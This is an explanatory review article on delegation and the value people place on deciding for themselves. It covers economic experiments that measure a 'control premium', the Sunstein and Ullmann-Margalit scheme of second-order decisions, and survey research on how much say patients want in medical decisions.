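# When people would rather not choose: the evidence on delegating decisions and avoiding the burden of choice

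## What it means to hand over a choice

Delegation is letting another person, a rule or a machine make a decision that one has the right to make. People often leave the choice of a drug to a doctor, the choice of shares to a fund manager, and the choice of restaurant to a friend who cares more about it. Sometimes a default (the option that takes effect if a person does nothing) settles the matter instead. Researchers in medicine, economics and psychology have studied how often people give up choices in these ways, and why. Their findings bear on an old claim in philosophy and economics that people value control over their own decisions for its own sake.

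People who want to give up a choice often still want some part in it. In *Examining chronic care patient preferences for involvement in health‐care decision making*, Zizzo, Bell and colleagues (2016) interviewed twenty people with Parkinson's disease. One of them, P10, left it to the doctor to decide whether to increase the medication, and added, "I like to know the reasons as to why he's making these decisions." Asked why the doctor should make the final decision, P10 cited confidence in the physician and a lack of the technical knowledge to go further alone. But the decision would still need P10's consent, and P10 thought that a treatment the patient did not want would not happen.

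P10 has a decision right, which is the recognised authority to make a given decision, whether or not its holder uses it. Economists distinguish two reasons why such a right might be worth having. Its instrumental value comes from results: a person who picks her own holiday is more likely to end up somewhere she enjoys. The intrinsic value of control is the worth a person places on deciding, apart from any better result that deciding brings. Put roughly, a person delegates when

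V(delegate) > V(self) − c + i

Here V(delegate) and V(self) are the values of the results the person expects from delegating and from deciding herself, c is the decision cost (the time, effort and discomfort of making the choice), and i is the intrinsic value of control. In this simplified model, someone with a large positive i will still delegate if the doctor's judgement is much better than her own, or if choosing would exhaust her. So an observer who sees only the delegation cannot tell whether i is positive, zero or negative.

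The claim under test is that i is positive for most people, meaning that they value making a decision for its own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, a 2013 working paper published in *Econometrica* in 2014, Bartling, Fehr and Herz trace this idea to John Stuart Mill, who counted liberty among the elements of wellbeing, to the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, and to psychologists who treat autonomy as an innate human need. Most subjects in their experiment gave up some expected money to keep the right to decide. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, found the same preference in Japan and France, and the only significant motive they could identify was self-reliance.

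More recent support comes from people judging on behalf of others. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare menus of hospitals that two similar patients might choose from. Over 80% of them, at least once, rated the menu with more freedom as better overall even though its best hospital was no better than the best one on the other menu. In an earlier laboratory study by Le Lec and Tarroux, people choosing for themselves did nearly the opposite, valuing a menu less than its best item alone. Ferreira and colleagues think those subjects may have feared making a mistake with the larger menu. Their guess is reasonable, and it would mean that people can value freedom of choice in principle while finding it a nuisance in their own lives.

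### Information, a say, the last word, and the way back

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating "control" as one thing. A person facing a decision may want any or all of the following: information about the options, a chance to give her view and have it taken into account, the final decision, and the power to take the decision back if she dislikes how the other person is handling it. P10 wants the information and keeps a veto, but gives up the final decision on doses.

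Medical researchers already separate most of these. Zizzo and colleagues used a scheme that divides a medical decision into information exchange, deliberation, and control of the decision. The 65 patients they surveyed scored far higher on wanting information (88 out of 100) than on wanting to decide (63), though the two scales use different questions, so the gap is only a rough guide. *Information, deliberation, and decisional control preferences for participation in medical decision‐making*, a study of Chinese cancer patients, found that almost three-quarters strongly wanted information and deliberation, while nearly two-thirds had little wish to control the decision itself. A survey question that offers only "active" or "passive" would misclassify many of these people. The same mixture appears outside medicine. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Americans often wanted AI agents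 (systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user) to do the work while a human kept final authority.

The power to take a decision back gets less attention than the other three, but it affects how much a person gives up by delegating. Delegation is revocable when the person can see what is being decided, overrule it and take the choice back. An investor who lets a manager trade for her gives up much less than a patient under general anaesthetic, because she can usually fire the manager next month, while the patient can't overrule anyone.

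This is why a person can want the right to decide without wanting to use it. Zizzo and colleagues found large support for the patient having the last word when doctor and patient could not agree, even though some patients in the group otherwise preferred to leave final decisions to the doctor. For people like that, the right to decide is something like insurance, which they hope never to need but would strongly object to losing.

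The reverse also happens, though probably less often, and some people would be better off without the right to decide at all. The sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin defended an independent judiciary partly because it let a king blame someone else for unpopular judgments. A similar argument supports independent central banks, since a president with no authority over interest rates does not have to answer for raising them. If the king could overrule his judges whenever he liked, this excuse would be much weaker. Someone who delegates to escape responsibility, unlike someone who delegates to save effort, therefore has a reason to make the delegation hard to reverse.

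### Choosing how to choose

Delegating is one of several ways to avoid making a decision on the spot. In *Second-Order Decisions* (1999), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit set out the alternatives. They define a second-order decision as the choice of a strategy for reducing the burdens, and the risk of error, of ordinary first-order decisions. For example, someone who resolves never to drink before dinner has made a second-order decision that makes each evening's first-order decision easy.

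The strategies differ in who bears the burden of deciding and when. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein, 2023), a later version of the article, sorts them by how much thought they require beforehand and how much at the moment of choice.

| Strategy | Example | Thought beforehand | Thought at the moment of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Never park illegally | High | Low |
| Presumption | Never park illegally unless circumstances really require it | High | Low, except when the exception comes up |
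| Small steps | Live together before deciding whether to marry | Low | Low at each step |
| Picking | Flip a coin | Low | Low |
| Delegation | Ask a friend to choose the restaurant | Low | Possibly high, for the friend |

In a fourth combination, people think a lot both before and during the decision. This happens with very large decisions, such as whether to leave a marriage, and among anxious people.

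Delegating a decision may not remove the effort of making it, but instead move that effort to someone else, who may or may not mind. For years Sunstein asked a friend, a behavioural economist, where he would like to have lunch, until on one occasion the friend asked Sunstein to choose because he hated deciding. If Sunstein likes picking restaurants, this reduces the total burden, but if he hates it as much as his friend does, the burden has only shifted. Sunstein notes that a spouse who hands over every household decision may be acting unfairly even if both agree to the arrangement. People can also delegate to themselves at a later date. A person who puts off deciding whether to buy a house has, in a sense, left the decision to her future self, perhaps because she will know more then, or perhaps only because deciding today is unpleasant.

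The article recommends choosing the strategy that minimises the combined burden of making decisions and harm from the resulting errors. Rules suit cases that come up often and look alike, where not having to think each time is worth a few mistakes. Delegation suits people who have a trustworthy delegate and either cannot produce a workable rule or do not trust their own judgement. But the delegator has to decide whom to trust, which can take longer than the original decision, and then has to worry about whether the delegate is making careless or self-interested choices.

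Sunstein notes that the "sum" is a loose way of speaking, since decision costs include boredom, stress, guilt and expected regret as well as time, and no common unit covers them all. He treats responsibility as a different kind of cost, because people sometimes want to decide even when others would decide better, and sometimes want to be rid of a decision even when others would decide worse. If he is right about the second case, some delegation has nothing to do with getting a better result.

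### Why people delegate

Five reasons for delegating recur in the research. They predict different behaviour, which is what makes it possible to tell them apart.

- The other person knows more. Someone who delegates for this reason expects a better result, and should take the decision back once she has the same knowledge.
- Choosing costs effort. Here delegation should become less common when the options are few or easy to compare, even if the delegate is as good as before.
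- The person fears regret, the expected pain of learning that another choice of her own would have turned out better. This should matter most when she will find out how the rejected options did.
- The person fears blame and delegates so that responsibility for a bad result falls on someone or something else. It should matter less when nobody will ever learn who decided.
- Doing nothing is easier. In this case there may be no wish to delegate at all, and changing the default should change the outcome.

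Only some of these reasons count against the claim that people value control for its own sake. In the inequality above, a patient who defers to a neurologist's knowledge is responding to V(delegate) and a tired shopper is responding to c, so neither choice is evidence about the value of control itself. Regret and blame are harder to place. These feelings come from having been the one who decided, so it seems natural to count them inside i, where they lower it and might make it negative. On that view, an experiment that measures i as whatever remains after accounting for results is measuring the net effect of the pleasant and unpleasant sides of deciding. A small positive figure could then result from strong feelings in both directions that mostly cancel out.

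### Three kinds of evidence

Surveys record what people say they want. They are cheap and can reach patients or voters whom researchers could not bring into a laboratory. Their typical error is that the answer depends heavily on the question. In the Parkinson's survey, 57% of patients agreed that they would want the doctor to take greater control as their illness got worse. Yet when the same survey described particular situations, they wanted slightly more say over a worsening of their Parkinson's symptoms than over routine care (4.9 against 4.4 on a ten-point scale). *Congruence between patients’ preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, similarly found that patients more often wanted a passive role when asked in general terms than when asked about a specific treatment. They also wanted one more often when asked after the event, though some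 of them may just have been making peace with what had already happened.

Experiments put money at stake, so they record revealed preferences, meaning the preferences people show when their choices have consequences. The typical error in reading these results is to mistake a belief for a taste. A subject who keeps a decision instead of passing it to a stranger may enjoy deciding, but she may also expect the stranger to choose badly, dislike the risk, or resent the stranger's share of the payoff. Bartling and colleagues point out that the bare choice to delegate or not mixes these motives together, and they designed their experiment around this problem.

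People can also delegate based on mistaken beliefs about which agent will serve them better. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), subjects could delegate to an AI agent that worked from data on their past choices or to one that worked from their written instructions. About 82% picked the agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other. But those who picked the agent working from instructions were wrong on average, since the other agent matched their preferences better.

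Records of behaviour, such as savings accounts and fund purchases, show how people handle large sums in real life, without an experimenter watching. The typical error in reading them is to treat inaction as a decision. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, explain how this happens. A worker may know that her default pension contribution is wrong for her and plan to change it soon. Waiting one more day makes almost no difference, so she puts it off, and does the same the next day. Years later, she appears in the record to have steadily accepted a plan she never wanted. Another worker with identical payroll data may keep the default because she takes it, perhaps wrongly, for her employer's considered advice, which is closer to real delegation.

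One remedy that Beshears and colleagues discuss is active choice, in which a person must choose and no default applies. This removes the problem of inertia, but it also removes the possibility of not choosing, which some people may want. Sunstein (2014) argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* that forcing such people to decide can itself be paternalistic. Researchers measuring preferences can easily avoid this problem by including "let someone else decide" among the options that people must actively choose from. A person who picks that option has made a choice, but the choice alone does not show whether she wanted expertise, less effort or someone else to blame.

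## Experiments in which people pay to keep control

If people value control for its own sake, they should be willing to lose some money to keep it. Economists define the control premium as the expected payoff people give up to make a decision themselves, and it is negative when they pay to avoid deciding. Several research groups have measured it in ways that separate wanting to decide from expecting to decide well, and most people in their experiments paid something to keep control.

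### Betting on one's own quiz answer

In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants made a series of choices between two bets before taking a quiz of logic questions. One bet paid $20 if the participant later answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if an anonymous partner answered a different question correctly. Before choosing, participants saw each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would get it right. To encourage honest estimates, the experimenters sometimes used a participant's estimate to decide whether she would be paid based on the quiz answer or on a lottery with known odds, so overstating her chances could leave her with the worse of the two.

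Each question was equally likely to appear on either side of a bet, so someone with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would bet on herself half the time. Participants' beliefs were somewhat too optimistic, and if they had acted on them, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They actually did so 64.9% of the time.

That gap of 8.5 percentage points is probably an upper estimate. In Owens and colleagues' 2012 working paper, the 64.9% figure comes from 22 people who looked at the two questions and picked one without estimating any probabilities. The other participants saw their own estimates on the screen as they chose. They bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, against 56.3% predicted from the estimates. On those figures, overconfidence accounts for about two-thirds of the excess self-betting. Owens and colleagues suspect that seeing the estimates discouraged people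 from making a choice that so plainly lost money, and they treat the smaller gap as a lower bound. But nobody measured the beliefs of the 22, so they may also have been more overconfident than the others.

The estimated loss of 8 to 15% of expected earnings comes from two ways of measuring how large a disadvantage each participant would accept before she switched from betting on herself to betting on her partner. Suppose that someone still bets on herself when her chance of success is 5 percentage points lower than her partner's, but switches when it is 15 points lower. The first method puts her cutoff at the midpoint, 10 points, which is worth $2 on a $20 prize. By this method the average cutoff was 6 points, or $1.19. The second, stricter method assigns zero to everyone who never took a bet she considered worse, and it gives an average of 3.1 points, or $0.62. The chosen bets paid off about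 40% of the time, so they were worth $8.04 on average, and $0.62 and $1.19 are 8% and 15% of that.

Participants in this experiment chose the bet in every case and never delegated a decision. They paid to have their money depend on their own performance, which seems closer to wanting to do a task oneself than to wanting to make the decisions about it.

### Putting a price on the right to decide

Bartling and colleagues came closer to measuring the value of deciding itself. In their Zurich experiment, a "principal" starts with the right to run a project and can pass that right to an "agent". Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions, one better for the principal and the other better for the agent, and then chooses and pays for an effort level from 0 to 100. The effort level is the percentage chance that the project succeeds.

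1. The principal states the least effort at which she would delegate. The agent has already chosen his effort, but she does not know what it is. If it meets her minimum, he runs the project, and otherwise she does.
2. She also chooses the version and the effort that will apply if she keeps the decision.
3. The experimenters turn her answers into two lotteries. The control lottery contains the payoffs and odds she faces if she keeps the decision. The delegation lottery contains those she faces if the agent puts in exactly her minimum and picks the version he prefers.
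4. Later, she sees these lotteries mixed in with others, with no mention of delegation, and states the smallest certain sum she would accept in place of each.
5. The cash value of the delegation lottery minus that of the control lottery is the intrinsic value of the decision right.

The principal has no reason to misstate her minimum. If she set it too high, she would miss some delegations she would have welcomed, and if she set it too low, she would hand over the project on terms she dislikes. Her guess about what the agent has chosen does not affect which minimum is best for her, so her beliefs about the agent can't be mistaken for a preference for control.

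Suppose, with invented numbers, that success pays the principal 200 points under her preferred version and 180 under the agent's, and that failure pays 100 under both. If she keeps the decision, she will put in an effort of 50, which costs her 25 points and gives her an even chance of 175 or 75. She says she would delegate to an agent who puts in at least 50. At that level, delegating gives her an even chance of 180 or 100, since the agent bears the cost of the effort. By setting her minimum there, she implies that she is indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it, even though the delegation lottery is better. When she later prices the two lotteries with no decision attached, she values the control lottery at 120 points and the delegation lottery at 138. The difference of 18 points, or 15% of 120, is the value she placed on keeping the decision. A principal who cared only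 about her expected payoff would have been willing to delegate at an agent's effort of about 31.

Across ten versions of the game, the 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries on average, with a standard deviation of 15.6%. The average gap shrinks to 7.1% when the lotteries are compared by expected payoff instead of by the subjects' own pricing, though about the same share of people have a positive premium.

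Overconfidence can explain little here, because success depends on a chosen number and a roll of the dice, not skill. Subjects might still have imagined that their involvement improved their luck, so Bartling and colleagues let them pay to roll the dice themselves. Of the principals, 91% would pay nothing. People who were more averse to losses also did not value keeping the decision more highly than others did.

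The result held up when Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment in Cologne for *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights: A Note on Team vs Individual Decision-Making*, finding a premium of 17.0%. They also had pairs of people act jointly as the principal. Pairs that worked together smoothly had a premium of 8.6%, while the nine pairs in which someone felt excluded or gave up had one of 38.7%. Nine pairs is a small sample, and the researchers looked for this split after finding no overall difference between pairs and individuals, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the split suggests that the premium depends partly on circumstances, not only on the person.

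### What people are paying for

Ferreira and colleagues ran the same experiment in France and Japan with three kinds of agent. The first was a person, and the second was a computer program that set its effort at random. In the third version, the program made the decisions but a passive human received the agent's payoffs. The researchers could separate three motives by comparing the premiums subjects paid to keep control in each version. A wish for independence from other people's decisions can matter only when a person decides, and a wish for power can matter only when there is someone to have power over. If subjects still pay to keep control when the agent is a program and nobody else is affected, neither of these motives can explain it.

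Participants still paid to keep control, and about as much as before. Premiums ranged from 13 to 25% across the countries and versions. With the program alone, the decision right was worth 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. The estimates for independence and power were close to zero in France and somewhat negative in Japan, though the Japanese figures were only weakly significant. Ferreira and colleagues call the remaining motive self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision.

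Self-reliance is a label for whatever the program-only version measures. If people tend to set their minimums too high for some other reason, perhaps because a demanding standard feels prudent, that mistake would also be counted as self-reliance. Bartling and colleagues found that principals adjusted their minimums from game to game roughly as they should, by 0.74 points for every point of predicted change. That makes outright confusion unlikely, but someone who always asked for ten points too much would also adjust correctly between games. Ferreira and colleagues describe the setting as abstract and demanding.

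Neri and Rommeswinkel (2016), in *Decision rights*, modelled three reasons for valuing the right to decide: freedom, power, and dislike of interference. In their experiment, a player named the price she would pay to have her own choice between two options carried out. Dislike of interference mattered more than freedom or power. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that their own subjects, who had already chosen a project and an effort level, wanted to see that decision through, and that this desire crowded out any concern about interference. A preference for merely having a choice might not have this effect. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* similarly argues that people want to be the author of a result. This could explain why subjects in earlier work refused to use superior algorithms unless they could influence the prediction slightly.

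Both experiments found that people were not paying for power over others. The results differ on whether people paid to avoid interference from others or to carry out their own decisions. This matters for delegation in practice, because a person who only dislikes human interference gives up little by delegating to a machine, while a person who wants to carry out her own decisions gives up as much as she would by delegating to another person.

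### When the outcome is a loss

People might be keener to delegate when every option is bad, since choosing for themselves then exposes them to regret. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, tested this with 50 people who picked the better of two coloured shapes. In some rounds a correct pick won £10, and in others an incorrect pick lost £10. The outcomes were random, so participants were right half the time whatever they did. After 120 practice rounds, they could delegate each pick to a computer algorithm whose success rate and fee appeared on screen.

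Delegating was the better choice in half of the rounds, but participants did it in only about 29%. When delegating was better, they kept the decision 47% of the time for gains and 48% for losses. When keeping the decision was better, they delegated only about 5% of the time. For gains, participants had an even chance of delegating only when the algorithm's expected payoff was £8.15, compared with £5 for guessing. The £3.15 difference is the control premium, which was £4.18 for losses.

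Participants thought that they were right 57% of the time, so overconfidence explains part of the premiums. Allowing for it reduced them to £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses, which are far larger, relative to the sums involved, than the premiums in the other experiments. One explanation is that the algorithms charged fees, and someone who resents paying a fee for a guess would make the same choices as someone who values choosing.

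Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that their results go against the idea that people delegate unpleasant decisions to avoid regret. But the experiment is a weak test of that idea, because once participants could delegate, they never found out how their picks turned out. Participants who expected to learn that a bad pick had cost them £10 might have been more willing to let the algorithm decide.

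Other evidence suggests that people do value control differently when they face losses. *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, by DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, reports experiments in which having a choice made people more satisfied with their gains but not with their losses. Meemann's *On the economic value of decision rights* found that the value people place on a decision right varies with the size of the stakes, the risk, and whether they stand to gain or lose.

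### The people who pay nothing, or pay to delegate

How many people have no positive premium depends heavily on how one measures it.

| Study | Positive premium | Zero | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owens and colleagues, midpoint method | 66% | 15% | 19% |
| Owens and colleagues, stricter method | 26% | 65% | 9% |
| Bartling and colleagues | 83% | about 1% | 16% |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 89% | 11% (zero or negative) | |

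The many people with a premium of zero under the stricter method never took a bet that they thought was worse. Most of them did like control when it was free, since 19 of the 26 who faced at least one tie bet on themselves every time. Bartling and colleagues' data contain almost no zeros because each person's premium is an average of ten differences between cash values, which is rarely exactly zero. Some people who don't care either way must therefore have fallen among the 83% by chance, and others among the 16%.

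The Zurich method may also understate some principals' wish to delegate. In 15.8% of their decisions, principals set the minimum effort at 1, the lowest level allowed, which meant that they would delegate to practically anyone. They could not show whether they would have paid extra to avoid the decision, and Bartling and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the average premium. In additional sessions, however, they found that principals who set the minimum at 1 almost never had any unmeasured wish to delegate.

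In one condition of the experiment by Owens and colleagues, participants learned their partner's score on an earlier quiz, how confident he was, and how often previous participants had answered the question correctly. The overall premium nearly disappeared, with participants betting on themselves 59.7% of the time against a predicted 59.3%. Five people in that condition preferred to delegate, repeatedly betting on a partner they considered less likely to succeed. Owens and colleagues doubt that better information reduces the taste for control, because the average individual cutoff was higher in this condition than in the others. But that average excludes the person who bet against her own beliefs most often, because her choices fitted no consistent rule.

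### Small sums and easy decisions

All of these premiums are small in absolute terms. Subjects in Zurich valued the average decision right at about 27 points, or 1.60 Swiss francs, and took home about 75 francs. Subjects in France valued self-reliance at less than a euro. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' participants lost about 70p per round by delegating too seldom, which came to about 70p in all because they were paid the average of ten rounds. People might pay this much for control as they would for a better seat at the cinema.

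Bartling and colleagues found that the value of the decision right roughly doubled when they doubled all the payoffs, which suggests that it is more than a small fixed pleasure. But the largest prize rose only from about 17 francs to 34, so it would be a long extrapolation to conclude that people would give up 17% of a pension to pick the funds themselves. Some investors do the reverse and pay someone else to bet on a coin flip for them.

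The ease of the decisions probably matters more than the stakes. In terms of the earlier inequality, these experiments measure i, the intrinsic value of control, with c, the decision cost, held close to zero. Principals in Zurich had to choose a project and an effort level whether or not they delegated, so delegating saved them no thought. The quiz takers had to answer all their questions whichever bet they took. Delegating the choice of a shape saved a single click. A shopper comparing forty insurance policies, or a patient who would have to read about three treatments, would save a lot of effort by delegating, and might delegate even with the same taste for control as these subjects.

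Deciding was also rarely unpleasant in these games. Bartling and colleagues found that principals valued the right to decide less when their preferred project was considerably worse for the agent. They suggest that people dislike making decisions that hurt others, and that the value of deciding could turn negative if the results are bad enough.

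## Patients who want the doctor to decide

In the laboratory games, the decisions were easy and participants got little expert help by handing them over. Seriously ill patients often face hard decisions while frightened or in pain, and their doctors know far more about these decisions than they do. If people want to give up any choices, we would expect medical ones to be among them, and in several American surveys more than half of respondents have preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor.

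*Not All Patients Want to Participate in Decision Making* (Levinson, Kao and colleagues, 2005) reports a 2002 survey of a representative sample of 2,765 English-speaking American adults, who answered separate questions about looking for information, discussing the options and making the final decision. Almost everyone (96%) wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinion. But 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor, and 44% preferred to rely on the doctor for medical knowledge rather than look for information themselves. Women, people with more education and healthier people were more likely to want an active role, while Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely to prefer that the doctor decide. The preference for an active role rose with age until 45 and then fell.

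In a 2012 study of 8,308 general medicine patients at the University of Chicago Medical Center, 97% wanted doctors to offer them choices and consider their opinions, but 67% preferred to leave medical decisions to the doctor. Older patients, men, and those who often attended religious services were more likely to leave the decision to the doctor, and those with a university education were less likely to. All of these traits were weak predictors, though. For example, the odds of deferring to the doctor were 0.6 times as high for patients with a university education as for those who hadn't finished high school, a difference that would turn a share of 67% into about 55%.

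Studies conflict on whether sicker patients are more likely to leave decisions to the doctor. In Chicago, patients in poor health were less likely to do so, but in the national sample, healthier people wanted more say. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries*, which defends letting patients hand decision-making power to their doctors, cites a study by Neeraj Arora and Colleen McHorney with results similar to the national survey's. In that study, 69% of just over 2,000 Americans with chronic conditions preferred to leave decisions about their care to the doctor, and the more severely ill were more likely to prefer this.

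Since 96% of the national sample wanted to be consulted and 52% wanted the doctor to make the final decision, at least 48% must have wanted both. In Chicago, the same arithmetic gives at least 64%. So most people who wanted the doctor to decide also wanted to be consulted first.

### How the question changes the answer

The most common instrument for measuring these preferences is the Control Preferences Scale, which the nursing researcher Lesley Degner and her colleagues developed in Canada in the 1990s. It offers patients five roles:

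1. I make the final decision.
2. I make the final decision after seriously considering my doctor's opinion.
3. My doctor and I share responsibility for the decision.
4. My doctor makes the final decision after seriously considering my opinion.
5. I leave all decisions to my doctor.

Researchers usually collapse the five answers into two or three groups, and the grouping can affect the results more than the answers do. Kehl, Landrum and colleagues (2015), in *Association of Actual and Preferred Decision Roles With Patient-Reported Quality of Care*, surveyed 5,315 Americans with lung or colorectal cancer. They counted the first two roles as patient control, the third as shared and the last two as physician control, which gave 36%, 58% and 6%. *Do socio-economically disadvantaged patients prefer shared decision-making?* and *Shared Decision-Making and Role Preference Among Patients With Schizophrenia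 in Malaysia* instead counted the first three roles as active. Under that rule, the same answers would show 94% of the cancer patients wanting an active role, compared with the 36% Kehl and colleagues counted as wanting control.

Both rules group the fourth role with the fifth, so a patient who wants the doctor to decide after seriously considering her opinion counts as passive, just like one who would rather not be asked. Judging by the surveys of Levinson and colleagues and of the Chicago patients, the fourth role is probably much more common than the fifth. *Exploring patterns in psychiatric outpatients’ preferences for involvement in decision-making* describes a picture-card version of the scale that keeps a bit more detail. Patients pick their two favourite cards, so researchers can distinguish those who want to share the decision but lean towards the doctor from those who lean towards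 deciding themselves.

*Which questionnaires can be used to elicit patients’ preferences regarding patient-provider consultations?*, a 2025 review, describes the Autonomy Preference Index, which has 23 items and measures the wish to decide separately from the wish for information. Many of its items are statements that patients agree or disagree with, and this format seems to draw out deference. *Patient engagement in decision making and associated factors among outpatients* reports on a 2020 survey in Ethiopia that put four statements of this type to 406 people with chronic diseases. Of these patients, 83% agreed that the care provider should make the important medical decisions, and 87% agreed that they go along with the provider's advice even when they disagree with it. But agreeing with any of the four statements meant siding with the provider, so a patient who politely agreed with everything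 would look like one who wanted no say.

In the Problem-Solving Decision-Making Scale, which Raisa Deber and her colleagues also developed in Canada in the 1990s, respondents say who should carry out particular tasks in an imagined illness. Some are problem-solving tasks that call for medical expertise, such as working out the diagnosis or how likely a treatment is to succeed, while others depend on what the patient cares about, such as whether a longer life is worth the side effects. Someone could reasonably leave all the problem solving to the doctor and still want to choose the treatment. But if a survey asked only who should make "the important medical decisions", that person might well say the doctor, since a diagnosis sounds like one.

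The extremes a scale offers also matter. *The quality of instruments to assess the process of shared decision making* lists a seven-point scale from 1996 that runs from wanting the doctor to "tell me what to do" to wanting to decide without any information or recommendation. Few people who like making their own decisions would turn down information, so this scale probably makes them look less independent than they are.

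### Has the wish to defer declined?

Chewning, Bylund and colleagues (2012), in *Patient preferences for shared decisions*, reviewed 115 studies published between 1980 and 2007. Most patients preferred to share decisions with their doctors in 50% of the studies from before 2000 and in 71% of those from 2000 onwards. These are percentages of studies, so they do not mean that 71% of patients want to share decisions.

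Chewning and colleagues also found that the choice of questionnaire affected the result, so some of the trend may come from researchers switching questionnaires. *Representativeness of personality and involvement preferences in a web-based survey* avoids this problem by comparing men's answers to the Control Preferences Scale in an online survey with answers to the same scale that Degner and her colleague Jeff Sloan had collected 27 years earlier. The men in the online survey more often wanted a collaborative or active role, which fits the trend, though men who fill in online surveys may differ from Degner and Sloan's respondents in many other ways.

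The type of illness also seems to matter. The review *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making* found that cancer patients wanted a passive role more often than other patients did. *Participation preferences of health service users in health care decision‐making* reports that patients in most studies preferred to collaborate with the doctor, but that two systematic reviews of cancer care found a preference for a passive role. According to *Journey through the Decades*, a 2024 article on rectal cancer, a review of colorectal cancer patients also found that most favoured a passive role, though most wanted full information about their illness and treatment. These results are hard to reconcile with Kehl and colleagues' survey, which also covered colorectal cancer and in which only 6% preferred physician control. Differences in country, period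 and questionnaire could have contributed.

More recent surveys do not give a consistent figure either. *Effects of a shared decision making intervention for older adults* covers people with several chronic conditions, *Decision-Making Preferences among Advanced Cancer Patients in a Palliative Setting in Jordan* covers 200 patients, and *Kusankha Pamodzi* covers 50 cancer patients in Malawi. All three appeared in 2023.

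| Patients | Doctor decides | Shared | Patient decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults with several chronic conditions | 8% | 42% | 50% |
| Advanced cancer, Jordan | 41% | 35% | 25% |
| Cancer, Malawi | 24% | 70% | 6% |

The questions differed from survey to survey. In Jordan, for example, a "shared" decision could mean one that the patient made after consulting family. The Malawian sample is also very small. Still, a range of 8% to 41% is too wide to support any general statement about how many patients want the doctor to decide. Levinson and colleagues' figure of 52% comes from a 2002 question to Americans about the final decision. If the trend that Chewning and colleagues found has continued, the share would be lower now, but none of these newer surveys asked a national sample the same question.

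### When patients get the role they asked for

A patient who wants the doctor to decide should be happier when the doctor does. To check this, researchers ask patients which role they wanted and which they had. Across the 44 studies in the congruence review, the two roles matched for 60% of patients on average, and the rest generally wanted more say than they got. Matches were more common when researchers asked about preferences after the decision, again perhaps because some patients had come to accept what happened.

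Kehl and colleagues looked at whether patients thought better of their care when their role in decisions matched the one they preferred. The patients were diagnosed with cancer between 2003 and 2005 and answered questions three to six months later. They named the role they generally preferred and the role they had in each decision about surgery, chemotherapy or radiation, and they rated their care for each treatment they received. The table gives the percentage of treatments for which patients rated their care "excellent", adjusted for traits such as age, income, health and stage of cancer, with the number of treatments in brackets.

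| Role the patient wanted | Patient decided | Shared | Doctor decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient decides | 68.0% (1,813) | 67.2% (807) | 59.7% (290) |
| Shared | 68.6% (1,338) | 70.2% (2,905) | 60.2% (547) |
| Doctor decides | 65.0% (111) | 74.8% (143) | 56.8% (237) |

Ratings were lower when the doctor decided, whatever role the patient had wanted. Among patients who wanted the doctor to decide, 56.8% of treatments got the top rating when the doctor did so, against 74.8% when the decision was shared. This gap is larger than in the other two rows, but a test of whether the effect of the actual role depended on the preferred one was far from significant (P = 0.29). The data therefore suggest that patients who prefer to defer also give lower ratings when the doctor decides, but do not show that the difference is larger for them.

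Preferred and actual roles matched in about 60% of these treatments, the same as in the congruence review. Patients had less control than they wanted about as often as they had more (1,644 cases and 1,592). Having more control than they wanted did them little harm, if any. Patients who wanted to share a decision but ended up making it themselves gave nearly the same ratings as those who shared it.

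Patients who say they want to defer are not necessarily mistaken. Because the scale's responses are grouped, the bottom right cell can include patients who wanted the doctor to decide after considering their opinion but who had little or no input. The grouping counts them as having got what they wanted. If they make up many of the 237 cases, the low ratings there may come from patients who were not consulted. Kehl and colleagues also asked each patient for one preference covering all her cancer treatment, though she might have wanted different roles in surgery and in chemotherapy. And a patient who was unhappy with her care for other reasons may have been more inclined to remember, months later, that the doctor had decided everything.

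The same patients rated how well their doctors communicated. Those whose doctors had made the decision gave lower ratings here too, though among patients who preferred the doctor to decide, the difference could have been due to chance (P = 0.12). In a commentary summarised in *Most Cancer Patients Prefer Shared Decision Making*, Sarah Hawley and Reshma Jagsi called this result unsurprising, because the ratings covered things like whether doctors listened and encouraged questions, which are likely to be missing when a decision is not shared. They found the result on quality of care more compelling, but noted that it conflicts with earlier research in which patients were more satisfied when their preferred and actual roles matched. Much of that research was on breast cancer.

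Good communication might also explain some of the difference in quality ratings, because doctors who share decisions probably explain things better too, and patients may be rating the explanation. *Communication-related aspects drive senior patients' satisfaction with the process of decision-making* (Heidenreich, Fuchshofen and colleagues, 2026) states a similar conclusion in its title, about older people in cancer treatment. If that is right, a doctor who explained the options carefully and then made the decision might be rated nearly as highly as one who shared it. Kehl and colleagues' data can't show whether this is true.

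### Doctors who decline to give an opinion

Many patients who do not want the doctor to decide still want to know what she would do. Kehl and colleagues note that even patients who prefer to control their treatment may want a clear recommendation. Experiments in *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees’ judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) suggest that most people want one, at least when the choice is hard.

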